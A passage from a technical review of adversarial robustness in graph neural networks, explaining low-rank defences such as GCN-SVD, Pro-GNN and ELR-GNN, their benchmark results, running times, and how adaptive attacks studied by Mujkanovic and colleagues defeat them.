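The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into patterns and measures their strength:

$$A = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each term $u_i v_i^{\top}$ is a matrix of rank 1, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ is its weight. Keeping only the first $r$ terms gives $A_r$, the matrix of rank $r$ with the smallest sum of squared differences between its entries and those of $A$.

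Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) turned this into a defence in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*. They compute the SVD of the attacked adjacency matrix $A$, keep the $r$ largest components, and train a GCN on the resulting $A_r$ instead of $A$. They do the same to the feature matrix, because Nettack can change features too. Later researchers call the method GCN-SVD and usually describe only the edge part.

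The idea came from looking at what Nettack does to the singular values. Entezari and colleagues found that the large ones hardly moved and that the differences were among the small ones. Their explanation starts from the matrix of changes, $\delta A$. When Nettack attacks a target directly, all the edges it changes meet at that target, so they form a star. The largest singular value of a star with $n$ edges is $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack's budget for a target with $d$ edges is $d + 2$, so its changes have a strength of

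$$\sigma_1(\delta A) = \sqrt{d + 2}$$

A community contains many edges that support the same pattern, and its singular value can be much larger. If $\sigma_r$, the smallest singular value the defender keeps, exceeds $\sqrt{d+2}$, the defence should discard the attack. It should therefore protect targets with fewer than $\sigma_r^2 - 2$ edges, which is 23 edges if $\sigma_r$ is 5.

Most nodes have few edges, so this would cover nearly the whole graph. For $r = 10$, Entezari and colleagues estimated that only 0.13% of nodes in Citeseer, 0.19% in Cora-ML and 0.37% in Polblogs have at least $\sigma_r^2$ edges.

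### What happens to the inserted edge

The argument compares the strength of the attack with that of the graph as if the two had separate lists of components. But the defender decomposes their sum, in which the components mix. The two triangles show the difference. After the attacker joins nodes 3 and 4, the singular values are 3.41, 2.73, 0.73, 0.59, 0 and 0. The inserted edge has a strength of 1 by itself, well below the second value, so a rank-2 approximation should remove it. These are the weights that result:

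| Pair of nodes | Weight in the attacked graph | Weight in the rank-2 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes in the same triangle | 1 | 0.97 or 1.00 |
| Nodes 3 and 4 (the inserted edge) | 1 | 0.56 |
| Node 3 with 5 or 6, and node 4 with 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Node 1 or 2 with 5 or 6 | 0 | −0.11 |

The edges inside the triangles barely change, but the inserted edge keeps more than half its weight. The sparse graph has also become dense. All eight pairs that had no edge now have a weight, and four of these weights are negative. On Cora, the approximation can replace 5,069 edges with a table of about 6.2 million weights, nearly all for pairs of papers that never cited each other.

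The filter spreads the false edge across the second triangle without removing much of its influence. Node 3 now has a weight of 0.56 to node 4 and 0.21 to each of nodes 5 and 6, which adds up to 0.98, almost as much as the single edge the attacker inserted. If the nodes in the first triangle have a score of +1 and those in the second −1, a plain average gives node 3 a score of 0.50 after the attack, and a weighted average gives it 0.52 after the filter.

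This example is a difficult case for the method because the false edge connects to one of the two patterns that the filter keeps. In a real graph, many nodes contribute little to the strongest components, and an edge to one of them can almost disappear, even if it is genuine. A paper with three citations forms a small star with a strength of only $\sqrt{3}$. Unless those citations fit a larger pattern, the cut that removes Nettack's edges will remove them too.

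Choosing $r$ is a compromise. With one component, the two triangles merge and the inserted edge, with a weight of 0.85, becomes stronger than any edge inside them. With three components, the inserted edge also has a weight of 0.85, and with four, the approximation reproduces the attacked graph exactly.

### GCN-SVD's original tests

Entezari and colleagues followed the Nettack paper's procedure. In each of five random splits of the data, they attacked 40 nodes, some chosen by confidence and others at random, as in the first tests of GCN-Jaccard. They used Nettack to change both edges and features, then trained the GCN on the altered graph. Rank 10 worked best of the four they tried (5, 10, 15 and 50). The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly.

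| Graph | Clean, no defence | Clean, GCN-SVD | Nettack, no defence | Nettack, GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 83 | 80 | 2 | 64 |
| Cora-ML | 82 | 76 | 1 | 59 |
| Polblogs | 90 | 84 | 9 | 62 |

Ten components out of more than a thousand were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, including on Polblogs, where GCN-Jaccard does not work.

The choice of targets may make GCN-SVD look more effective than it is. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, warn that this way of choosing them can under-represent nodes with many edges. Such nodes are usually harder to attack, but GCN-SVD's own formula predicts that the defense will fail on them because the attacker's budget is larger. Entezari and colleagues' results for t-PINE, which describes each node by a short vector computed from a low-rank approximation, are consistent with that prediction.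 Nettack lowered t-PINE's accuracy only slightly on Citeseer (74% to 72%) and Cora-ML (68% to 64%), but on Polblogs accuracy fell from 87% to 30%. They suggest that the drop was larger on Polblogs because the targets there have more edges, so Nettack made more changes.

They also built an attack against their own defence, which few researchers did at the time. LowBlow reshapes Nettack's changes so that they fall among the strong components. With the filter in place, the GCN classified only 31% of the targets correctly on Citeseer, 35% on Cora-ML and 38% on Polblogs. Entezari and colleagues played down the threat because LowBlow visibly altered the number of edges on the best-connected nodes. When they kept only changes that preserved the distribution of edges per node, the attack moved back to the weak components. They concluded that the filter can remove any unnoticeable attack. This general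 claim is based on two related attacks and one test of noticeability, and the adaptive attacks mentioned above contradict it in practice.

### The cost on a clean graph

Most graphs are not under attack most of the time, so a filter's effect on clean graphs matters. GCN-SVD does worse on them than the feature-based filters. *Are All Edges Necessary?* tested a filter that deletes the edges with the lowest weights in the SVD approximation. It reduced accuracy on clean Cora from 83.4% to 78.5%, the largest loss among the methods compared on that graph, and the paper rejects SVD as a purification method for this reason. The Jaccard filter reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 points in the same test.

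Other measurements of the accuracy lost on clean graphs vary widely. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) reports a drop from 82.7% to 78.1% on clean Cora-ML. Under four transferred attacks with a budget of 10%, the filtered model scored between 71.9% and 75.5%, compared with 62.2% to 66.2% for a plain GCN. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) reports a larger drop on clean Cora, from 80.4% to 64.2%. The number of components kept probably explains part of the spread, because a rank low enough to remove an attack may also be too low to describe the graph.

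### Pro-GNN's objective

GCN-SVD makes one cut, before training, and never finds out whether the result helps the classifier. Pro-GNN removes this limitation by treating the cleaned graph as something to learn. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, introduced it for poisoning attacks that change edges and leave features alone. (Jin also led the survey cited earlier.) The method looks for a table of edge weights $S$ and model weights $\theta$ that together minimise

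$$\|A - S\|_F^2 \;+\; \alpha\|S\|_1 \;+\; \beta\|S\|_* \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(X^{\top}\hat{L}X\right) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, \mathcal{Y}_L)$$

where $S$ must be symmetric and every weight must lie between 0 and 1. The five terms are:

- **Closeness.** $\|A-S\|_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between the observed graph and the cleaned one. An attacker has a limited budget, so the true graph should not be far from the observed one.
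- **Sparsity.** $\|S\|_1$ adds up all the weights, which discourages the method from giving a small weight to every pair, as GCN-SVD does.
- **Low rank.** The nuclear norm $\|S\|_*$ adds up the singular values. The rank itself jumps between whole numbers, which makes it hard to minimise, and the nuclear norm is the usual substitute.
- **Feature smoothness.** The fourth term equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left(x_i/\sqrt{d_i} - x_j/\sqrt{d_j}\right)^2$, where $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$ and $d_i$ is the total weight of its edges. A strong edge between nodes with different features makes it large. This is the homophily assumption behind GCN-Jaccard, as a penalty instead of a cut-off.
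- **Classification.** $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GNN}}$ is the GCN's ordinary training loss, the error on the nodes whose labels $\mathcal{Y}_L$ are known, when it passes messages over $S$.

The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts.

The triangles show why the low-rank term is useful. Deleting any edge raises the closeness term by 2, because two entries of the matrix change from 1 to 0, and lowers the sparsity term by $2\alpha$, so these terms don't distinguish false edges from genuine ones. But deleting the inserted edge lowers the nuclear norm from 7.46 to 6, while deleting a genuine edge from one of the two clean triangles raises it from 6 to 6.83. With $\beta$ = 1.5, deleting the inserted edge lowers the low-rank term by about 2.2, which outweighs the increase in the closeness term even without using features or labels.

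### Learning the graph and the model in turn

The graph and the model depend on each other, so Pro-GNN updates them alternately. It starts with $S = A$ and random model weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. Move $S$ a short way in the direction that most reduces the closeness, feature and classification terms.
2. Compute the SVD of $S$, subtract a fixed amount from every singular value, and set any that become negative to zero.
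3. Subtract a fixed amount from every edge weight, again stopping at zero.
4. Make $S$ symmetric by averaging it with its mirror image, and force all weights into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Hold $S$ fixed and train the GCN on it for a few steps.

Steps 2 and 3 handle the low-rank and sparsity terms, which ordinary gradient steps handle badly because they are not differentiable everywhere. Step 2 resembles GCN-SVD but is gentler. Subtracting 0.75, for example, would change the singular values of the attacked triangles from 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59 to 2.66, 1.98, 0 and 0. This also shrinks the strong components, which the closeness term then pulls back towards the observed graph. In practice each subtraction is small, and the effect builds up over many rounds. Step 4 prevents the negative weights that appear in GCN-SVD's output.

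### Pro-GNN's original tests

Jin and colleagues compared the methods under Metattack, with 10% of the nodes labelled for training and 10% for validation. They tuned GCN-SVD's rank for each case, choosing from six values between 5 and 200. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Without features" is Pro-GNN without the smoothness term, the only version they could run on Polblogs.

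| Graph | Edges changed | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN without features | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| Cora | 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Cora | 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 0% | 72.0 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Citeseer | 25% | 56.9 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| Polblogs | 0% | 95.7 | – | 95.3 | 93.2 | – |
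| Polblogs | 5% | 73.1 | – | 89.1 | 93.3 | – |
| Polblogs | 25% | 49.2 | – | 48.7 | 63.2 | – |
| Pubmed | 0% | 87.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Pubmed | 25% | 75.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

Pro-GNN lost almost no accuracy on clean graphs and kept most of it under attack. GCN-SVD stayed accurate on Pubmed, and on Polblogs when the attack budget was small, but it was hardly better than a plain GCN on heavily poisoned Cora and Citeseer. Jin and colleagues attribute these weak results to GCN-SVD being designed for Nettack. Metattack spreads its changes across the graph, so they don't form one small star around a target, and the formula for $\sigma_1(\delta A)$ doesn't apply.

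Pro-GNN also did well against Nettack. On Citeseer, with five changes to each target, it improved on the plain GCN by 23% and on the other defences by 11%. Jin and colleagues found that false edges had much smaller weights than genuine ones in the graphs Pro-GNN learned for Pubmed and Polblogs after Metattack.

A network that classifies nodes by their features alone, ignoring the edges, scored 62.1% on Cora at a 25% budget. This was higher than GCN-Jaccard or GCN-SVD, so discarding the graph would have worked better there than filtering it with either method. Pro-GNN beat the features-only network on all four graphs, by 7.6 points on Cora, 5.2 on Citeseer, 11.4 on Polblogs and nearly 3 on Pubmed, which shows that it had recovered useful information from the poisoned edges.

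At high attack budgets, much of Pro-GNN's advantage on Cora came from node features. Without the feature smoothness term, it did slightly better at a 5% budget but 13 points worse at 25%. So although Pro-GNN is based on the idea of low rank, on a badly damaged graph it relies on homophily much as GCN-Jaccard does, and would presumably have the same problem on graphs where genuine neighbours differ.

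### What the labels add

The classification term lets Pro-GNN use the training labels when it cleans the graph, which GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD do not. If a false edge pulls a labelled paper towards the wrong class, step 1 reduces that edge's weight because doing so lowers the training loss. A genuine edge between two unlike papers can also survive if it helps the model classify one of them. This information covers only part of the graph, because only a tenth of the nodes have training labels and a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on edges within two steps of it.

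To measure the benefit, Jin and colleagues built a two-stage version that first cleans the graph without the classification term and then trains a GCN on the result. On Cora, the comparison under Metattack was:

| Edges changed | Two stages | Graph and model together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| 15% | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 70.6 | 69.7 |

With few false edges, learning the two together gave accuracy almost nine points higher than the two-stage version. The two-stage version did worse than an undefended GCN, which scored 76.6%, so it was probably removing genuine structure that the labels would have protected. At 25% false edges, learning the two together no longer helped. Tests with one term at a time are consistent with this pattern. The classification term alone worked best when the attacker had changed few edges and got worse as the budget grew. The low-rank term was the most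 useful single addition.

### Running times

The original GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN papers don't report how long their methods take. Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, timed both methods on one graphics card, training each for 1,000 rounds on graphs that Metattack had poisoned with a 25% budget. They compared the two with their own method, ELR-GNN.

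| Graph | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | ELR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65 seconds | 18.6 hours | 119 seconds |
| Citeseer | 62 seconds | 12.2 hours | 89 seconds |
| Polblogs | 22 seconds | 2.1 hours | 52 seconds |

On Cora, a graph of fewer than 2,500 nodes, Pro-GNN took about 1,000 times as long as GCN-SVD. Alchihabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the nuclear norm. GCN-SVD decomposes the matrix once and needs only its few largest components, so the decomposition took about 6 of its 65 seconds. Pro-GNN decomposes the matrix in every round and needs all the components because it shrinks each one. With standard methods, the work of a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so a graph with ten times as many nodes needs about a thousand times the work in each round.

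Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Talos*, likewise trace the computational demands of both methods to the SVD, and say that defences of this kind are hard to run efficiently on larger and more complex graphs.

Tuning multiplies these times, because Pro-GNN has four weights to set, besides two learning rates and the number of model updates per round. Jin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.00025 to 0.064, $\gamma$ from 0.0625 to 16 and $\lambda$ from 1.25 to 320, doubling the value each time, and $\beta$ from 0 to 5. Trying every combination of the first three would take 729 runs, or about a year and a half on one card at the speed that Alchihabi and colleagues measured on Cora. The search need not be that thorough, but the values do matter. A good value of $\beta$ raised accuracy by more than 10% compared with leaving the low-rank term out, while large values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ lowered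 it sharply, since both terms are smallest when the graph has no edges. *SFR-GNN* (2024) criticizes robust graph neural networks in general for having several such settings, some with wide ranges, and needing many training runs to find good values.

### Low rank without the long wait

ELR-GNN suggests that most of Pro-GNN's running time was avoidable. It computes the $d$ largest components of the attacked graph once, as GCN-SVD does, and represents the cleaned graph as

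$$A_d = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = U_d\, \Sigma_d^{1/2}$$

where $\Sigma_d$ holds the $d$ largest singular values and $U_d$ the vectors that go with them. It then keeps the singular values fixed and adjusts $U_d$ while it trains the GCN, so it uses labels as Pro-GNN does. The rank can never exceed $d$, which makes the nuclear norm unnecessary. Weights below a threshold become zero, so the result is sparse.

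With a 25% budget, ELR-GNN scored 76.7% on Cora, compared with 69.7% for Pro-GNN, and 73.2% on Citeseer, compared with 68.9%. It was weaker on clean Cora, scoring 80.7% against Pro-GNN's 82.9%. The initial decomposition was essential. When Alchihabi and colleagues started from random vectors instead on Polblogs, accuracy was close to 50% at most budgets, no better than guessing between two classes.

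All these methods compute their cleaned graph from one fixed set of edges. In the triangle example, a single new edge changed the approximate weight of every pair of nodes, so a defender cannot update GCN-SVD's output just by scoring the new edge. Pro-GNN's table $S$ has no row for a node that arrives after training. The later section on repeating a static filter covers how much computation it takes to rerun these methods and whether an old decomposition can be updated instead.

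## Seven defences tested by attacks designed against them

GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN all did well against transferred attacks, which are computed on an undefended model. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested these four defences and three others against attacks designed for each one. Measured robustness was about 40% lower on average than under transferred attacks, and almost half of the defences did worse under global attack than a GCN with no defence.

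Something similar had already happened in research on image classifiers. Two influential studies bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks and seven of nine defences, and adaptive attacks then became the standard test.

### Choosing the seven

Mujkanovic and colleagues collected 49 defences from major conferences and journals and sorted them by strategy. They picked one from most of the categories, usually the most cited one with public code. They chose the defences before running any experiments and reported results for every one they attacked, so they could not have selected only those that failed.

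| Strategy | Defences found | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph without using labels | 7 | GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD |
| Clean the graph while learning from labels | 4 | Pro-GNN |
| Train on attacked graphs, or for provable robustness | 10 | none |
| Change the training in other ways | 10 | GRAND |
| Reweight edges by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Reweight edges using probabilities | 6 | RGCN |
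| Replace the sum over neighbours with a more robust one | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
| Other changes to the model | 3 | none |

Three of these defences have not been described yet. GRAND trains on many copies of the graph, each with the features of random nodes blanked, and rewards the model for giving the same answer on every copy. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a fixed vector, and gives less weight to the parts with high variance. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted sum over neighbours with something close to a median, which a few extreme neighbours can't move far.

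The largest gap is adversarial training, which Mujkanovic and colleagues left out partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take a great deal of computation. Adversarial training also needs a clean graph to start from, which the defender doesn't have after a poisoning attack. The omission matters because adversarial training was one of the two general techniques that beat the dedicated defences in the *Graph Robustness Benchmark*.

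### Four kinds of attack on two graphs

The tests used Cora-ML, in a version with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, and Citeseer, with 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges. Both graphs have high homophily, meaning that most edges join nodes of the same class (80% in Cora-ML and 74% in Citeseer). The results are averages over five random splits of the nodes, each with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

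A global attack makes one set of changes to lower accuracy over all the test nodes, and here it could change up to 15% of the edges. A local attack tries to make the model misclassify a single node. For local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 120 targets per split, each with between 1 and 25 edges, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had edges. They ran both kinds of attack as evasion and as poisoning, which gave four settings, and the original papers had often covered only one or two of them.

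For each budget they kept the most damaging attack, even if it was made for another defence. They compared the result with a transferred attack computed on an ordinary GCN. For global attacks, the transferred attack was the strongest of several, so even the transferred attacks were probably harder to withstand than those in most earlier papers.

Many defences did badly with their original settings. To avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings, the team retuned them all to improve robustness against adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, and tuned the plain GCN the same way. Retuning helped most of the defences, but the team could not substantially improve on GNNGuard's original settings.

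Mujkanovic and colleagues tested GNNGuard as implemented in its published code, which they found to differ from the formulas in the GNNGuard paper. The code drops every edge whose cosine similarity is below a fixed cut-off of 0.1 and turns off the learned pruning step.

### Measuring robustness without fixing a budget

Comparing defences at a single budget can be misleading, because one may do better when the attacker changes 2% of the edges and another at 10%. A defence can also look robust because it barely uses the graph. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard deleted every edge of Chameleon, a graph in which neighbours tend to differ, and no attack on the edges changed any of its predictions.

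For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore measured how much a model still gains from the graph across the whole range of useful budgets:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\right)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy after the strongest attack the team found with budget $b$, and $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that uses only the features. The integral stops at $b_0$, where the two accuracies are equal, because beyond that budget the defender would do better to ignore the graph. The name stands for relative area under the curve. They scaled the result so that 0 means no better than the MLP and 1 means perfect accuracy.

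Suppose the MLP scores 65%. One defence scores 85% on the clean graph and falls in a straight line to 65% at a budget of 5%. Another starts at 75% and falls in a straight line to 65% at a budget of 10%. Before scaling, the areas above the MLP's accuracy are 20 × 5 / 2 = 50 and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50, so both defences get the same score. The second resists twice as many changes, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower. A defence that deletes every edge would score about 0.

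Local attacks broke nearly all targets within the maximum budget, so for these attacks the team used the area under the curve of targets still classified correctly.

### What happened to the scores

The scores for global attacks on Cora-ML were:

| Model | Poisoning, transferred | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, transferred | Evasion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | – | 0.12 | – | 0.21 |
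| GCN-Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The transferred attacks in this table are the strongest ones found against the tuned GCN. All seven defences beat the GCN under these attacks. Only GRAND beats it under adaptive poisoning, while RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC beat it under adaptive evasion, RGCN and GRAND by very little. GNNGuard scored best under transferred poisoning and second best under transferred evasion, but adaptive attacks put it below the undefended GCN in both settings.

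The average drop of 40% covers all four settings, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% refers to the area score, not to percentage points of accuracy. GCN-SVD's collapse explains only part of the drop, since the average in the table is still about 36% without it.

GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% when the attacker changed 2.5% of the edges before training, and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% after training. Choosing among the seven classes at random would give about 14%. LowBlow, the attack that Entezari and colleagues had built against their own filter, did less damage, even though it could give fractional weights to pairs of nodes while the new attacks could only add or remove whole edges.

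Results also varied between the two graphs, with GRAND a good choice on Citeseer but weaker on Cora-ML. Since researchers had developed most defences on these two graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues asked whether robustness might be even worse on others, but left the question open.

They found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, although researchers had reported one for image classifiers. Models that were more accurate on the clean graph also tended to score higher under attack. This is partly because the score is the area under a curve that starts at the clean accuracy, so a higher start adds area. The result still counts against the idea that a defender must give up clean accuracy for robustness, at least among these models. They allowed that stronger defences in future might show such a trade-off.

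### Why an attacker can get around a fixed filter

Most of these defences were designed around a property that separated false edges from genuine ones, such as low feature similarity, and researchers often found that property by studying a single attack. But from an attack that could use any edge, researchers can learn only which edges the attacker preferred. Once a filter removes those edges, the attacker can choose from those the filter keeps, and the defence works only if none of the remaining choices does much harm.

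In the earlier averaging example, a node with four true neighbours needed six false ones to change class. GCN-Jaccard's mildest threshold keeps any six false neighbours that each share one feature with the target, so the average is still (5 − 6)/11. The filter may even make the attack easier. If one of the four true neighbours shares no feature with the target, the filter deletes that edge, and five false edges are then enough because the average becomes (4 − 5)/9. This may be one reason why some defended models did worse than the plain GCN.

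The successful attacks changed edges in a way that fits this account. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attackers joined nodes of different classes as often against GCN-Jaccard as against a plain GCN, but used pairs with at least one feature in common. A shared word is apparently weak evidence that two papers belong to the same class. The first working attack on this filter took about half an hour to develop.

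GNNGuard restricted the attacker more. Attacks on it had to join nodes with very similar features, and they more often joined nodes of the same class. They also relied more on deleting genuine edges, which pruning cannot undo. Deletions made up 13.9% of the changes in local attacks on GNNGuard, compared with 2.3% for a plain GCN. The filter blocked some of the attacker's usual choices, but attacks using the remaining ones were still effective.

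GCN-SVD keeps the strongest patterns in the graph, and on these graphs a few well-connected nodes dominate those patterns. False edges to such nodes tend to survive the filter. In global attacks on GCN-SVD, the nodes at the ends of the changed edges had an average of 19.9 edges, compared with 2.0 in attacks on a plain GCN. (Developing the first version of this attack took about three days.)

Entezari and colleagues argued that changes to the strong patterns would be noticeable. Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that it is unclear how a defender could notice them without knowing the clean graph. They also found effective attacks on a plain GCN that changed the strong patterns, so the premise that attacks mainly affect the weak ones does not always hold.

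Pro-GNN has no single rule for an attacker to avoid, and attacking it took a combination of adjustments, but the principle is similar. If a defence favours graphs with low rank or similar neighbours, an attacker can look for harmful changes that keep the rank low or the neighbours similar.

Different filters fail in different ways. The attacks designed for GCN-SVD hardly hurt the other models, which all scored at least 0.48 against them. Testing a new filter on attacks made for older ones therefore cannot show that it is safe.

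### Upper and lower bounds

The worst-case accuracy of a model is the lowest accuracy that any permitted set of changes can cause. Computing it directly would mean checking every such set, so researchers try to bound it from both sides:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the best known attack}$$

An attack gives an upper bound on a defence's worst-case accuracy. If an attack reduces accuracy to 70%, the worst case is 70% or lower, and a better attack may reduce accuracy further. Even an adaptive attack that fails therefore does not prove that a defence is robust. The lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the attack budget can alter a particular prediction.

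In the 2022 results, the strongest poisoning attacks designed against the plain GCN left it with a score of 0.12, but an attack designed against Pro-GNN reduced that to 0.10, which shows that these upper bounds can be loose. At 0.10 the GCN ties with GCN-Jaccard, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard, so small differences in the table do not establish a ranking. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the estimate for the GCN is probably tighter than those for the defences, because many researchers have worked on attacking it. If so, the comparison is still biased towards the defences.

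Later work has lowered the upper bounds further. Most attacks use gradients, which indicate how a small change in an edge's weight would affect the model's error. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) instead used an evolutionary search, which tests whole sets of edge changes and keeps improving the most damaging ones. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. It needs only the model's outputs, so a filter that disrupts the gradients does not stop it.

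Akhondzadeh and colleagues also point out that many evasion tests train the model on the same graph that the attacker later changes, so the model can in principle appear perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph. The evasion tests of 2022 have this weakness too. *EvA* avoids it by training on only part of the graph and attacking nodes that the model has not seen.

Progress on lower bounds is slower. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a tool that determines whether any attack within a budget can change the prediction for a given node. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case, and the tool's running time can grow exponentially with the number of edges the attacker might change. The tool was faster than earlier methods, but Lu and colleagues say such verification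 is still limited to very small networks, with about three layers. It also assumes standard message passing, in which each node takes the sum, average or maximum of its neighbours' features, so it gives no direct guarantee for a model that filters the graph first, such as GCN-SVD.

The evidence from attacks also comes mostly from small graphs, because most of the seven defences do not run well on large ones. The main tests used graphs of fewer than 2,500 nodes. For one test on a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues used a version of the GCN-Jaccard filter that compares features by cosine similarity. In a single run, the filter gave some protection against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a plain GCN against an adaptive one.

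### How much would a real attacker know?

The adaptive attacks assume the attacker knows the graph, the model, its weights and the defence, which few real attackers would. Zheng and colleagues argue that the most common case in practice is a model that its owner has already trained and keeps secret, and they designed their benchmark around it. Ngo and colleagues also call full knowledge a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and they leave attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence out of their benchmark.

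Under these conditions the old filters perform much better. In more than 453,000 training runs, Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard the most effective defence on graphs with high homophily. When the attacker could change one edge per target, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.0% of the targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning across Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The same evasion attacks made an undefended GCN misclassify between 11% and 36%, depending on the attack and the graph. Under the global adaptive attacks of 2022, however, GNNGuard scored below an undefended GCN. The two results are compatible because the benchmark used off-the-shelf attacks, while the 2022 attacks were adapted to the defence. A defender therefore has reason to use GNNGuard if the main worry is off-the-shelf attacks, but not if the attacker is likely to study the system.

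The protection a node gets from having many edges again depended on the budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes per target and found well-connected nodes hard to attack even without a defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues scaled the budget to the target's number of edges and found such nodes as easy to attack as those with few edges. Whether an attacker could realistically add dozens of false edges to mislead the model about a well-connected account depends on the application.

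A defence should not rely on the attacker's ignorance. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that it is unreasonable to expect a defence to stay completely secret, and that a good one should keep some of its strength when attackers know something about it. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) says that in fraud detection and security the opponent is real and actively adapts.

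The other reason is that transferred attacks can be much stronger than the usual ones. In the poisoning tests on Cora-ML, attacks designed against Pro-GNN reduced GNNGuard's score to 0.15, compared with 0.26 for attacks designed against a plain GCN. They reduced the scores of GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC as much as attacks designed specifically for those two did. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's defence can therefore, in some cases, do nearly as much damage as one who does, by designing the attack against a better substitute model. In the evasion tests, attacks designed against Pro-GNN mostly transferred no better than those designed against the GCN.

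### Adaptive testing in 2025 and 2026

Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks before publishing them. They released their collection of attacked graphs as a minimum test. A new defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, since GCN-SVD would have partly passed if the collection had not included the attacks designed for it.

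Recent papers have followed this advice to different degrees. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that leaves a pre-trained model unchanged and adds learned adjustments to the features of nodes that seem vulnerable, such as those with few edges or with neighbours unlike themselves. The paper reports results against strong and varied adaptive attacks from the 2022 collection, but other researchers had adapted those attacks to other defences, so for GPromptShield they are transferred attacks.

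*RGDM* (2026) uses a generative model to produce additional graph structures for training. Its main experiments attack the graph before applying the defence. In its adaptive test, reported in an appendix, an attacker who knows about the defence runs Metattack on the final graph it produces, with a budget of 25%, so the defence has no chance to clean up the changes. In this test, adding RGDM to SG-GSR, an existing defence, improved the result on Citeseer by 3.9%. The test doesn't cover an attacker who changes the original graph in ways chosen to survive the cleaning, which is how the attacks of 2022 defeated the fixed filters.

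In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a threat model closer to the one recommended in the 2022 paper. Their purifier, ProGAP, learns to detect false edges on one graph and then adapts to others. The attacker has complete access to the edge detector, its adjustments and the classifier, and looks for changes that get past the purifier and still mislead the classifier. They treat this separately from performance under the usual transferred attacks.

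Other work still omits adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues' language-model filter, for example, was tested only against attackers who didn't know about it. Ngo and colleagues ran one gradient-based attack both with and without access to the defended model, and found only marginal differences. This is weak evidence that the defences are safe, since Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that a standard gradient attack can fail simply because a defence's thresholds and matrix decompositions make the gradients unreliable.

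## Ranking edges by their effect on the whole graph: KCES and Spade

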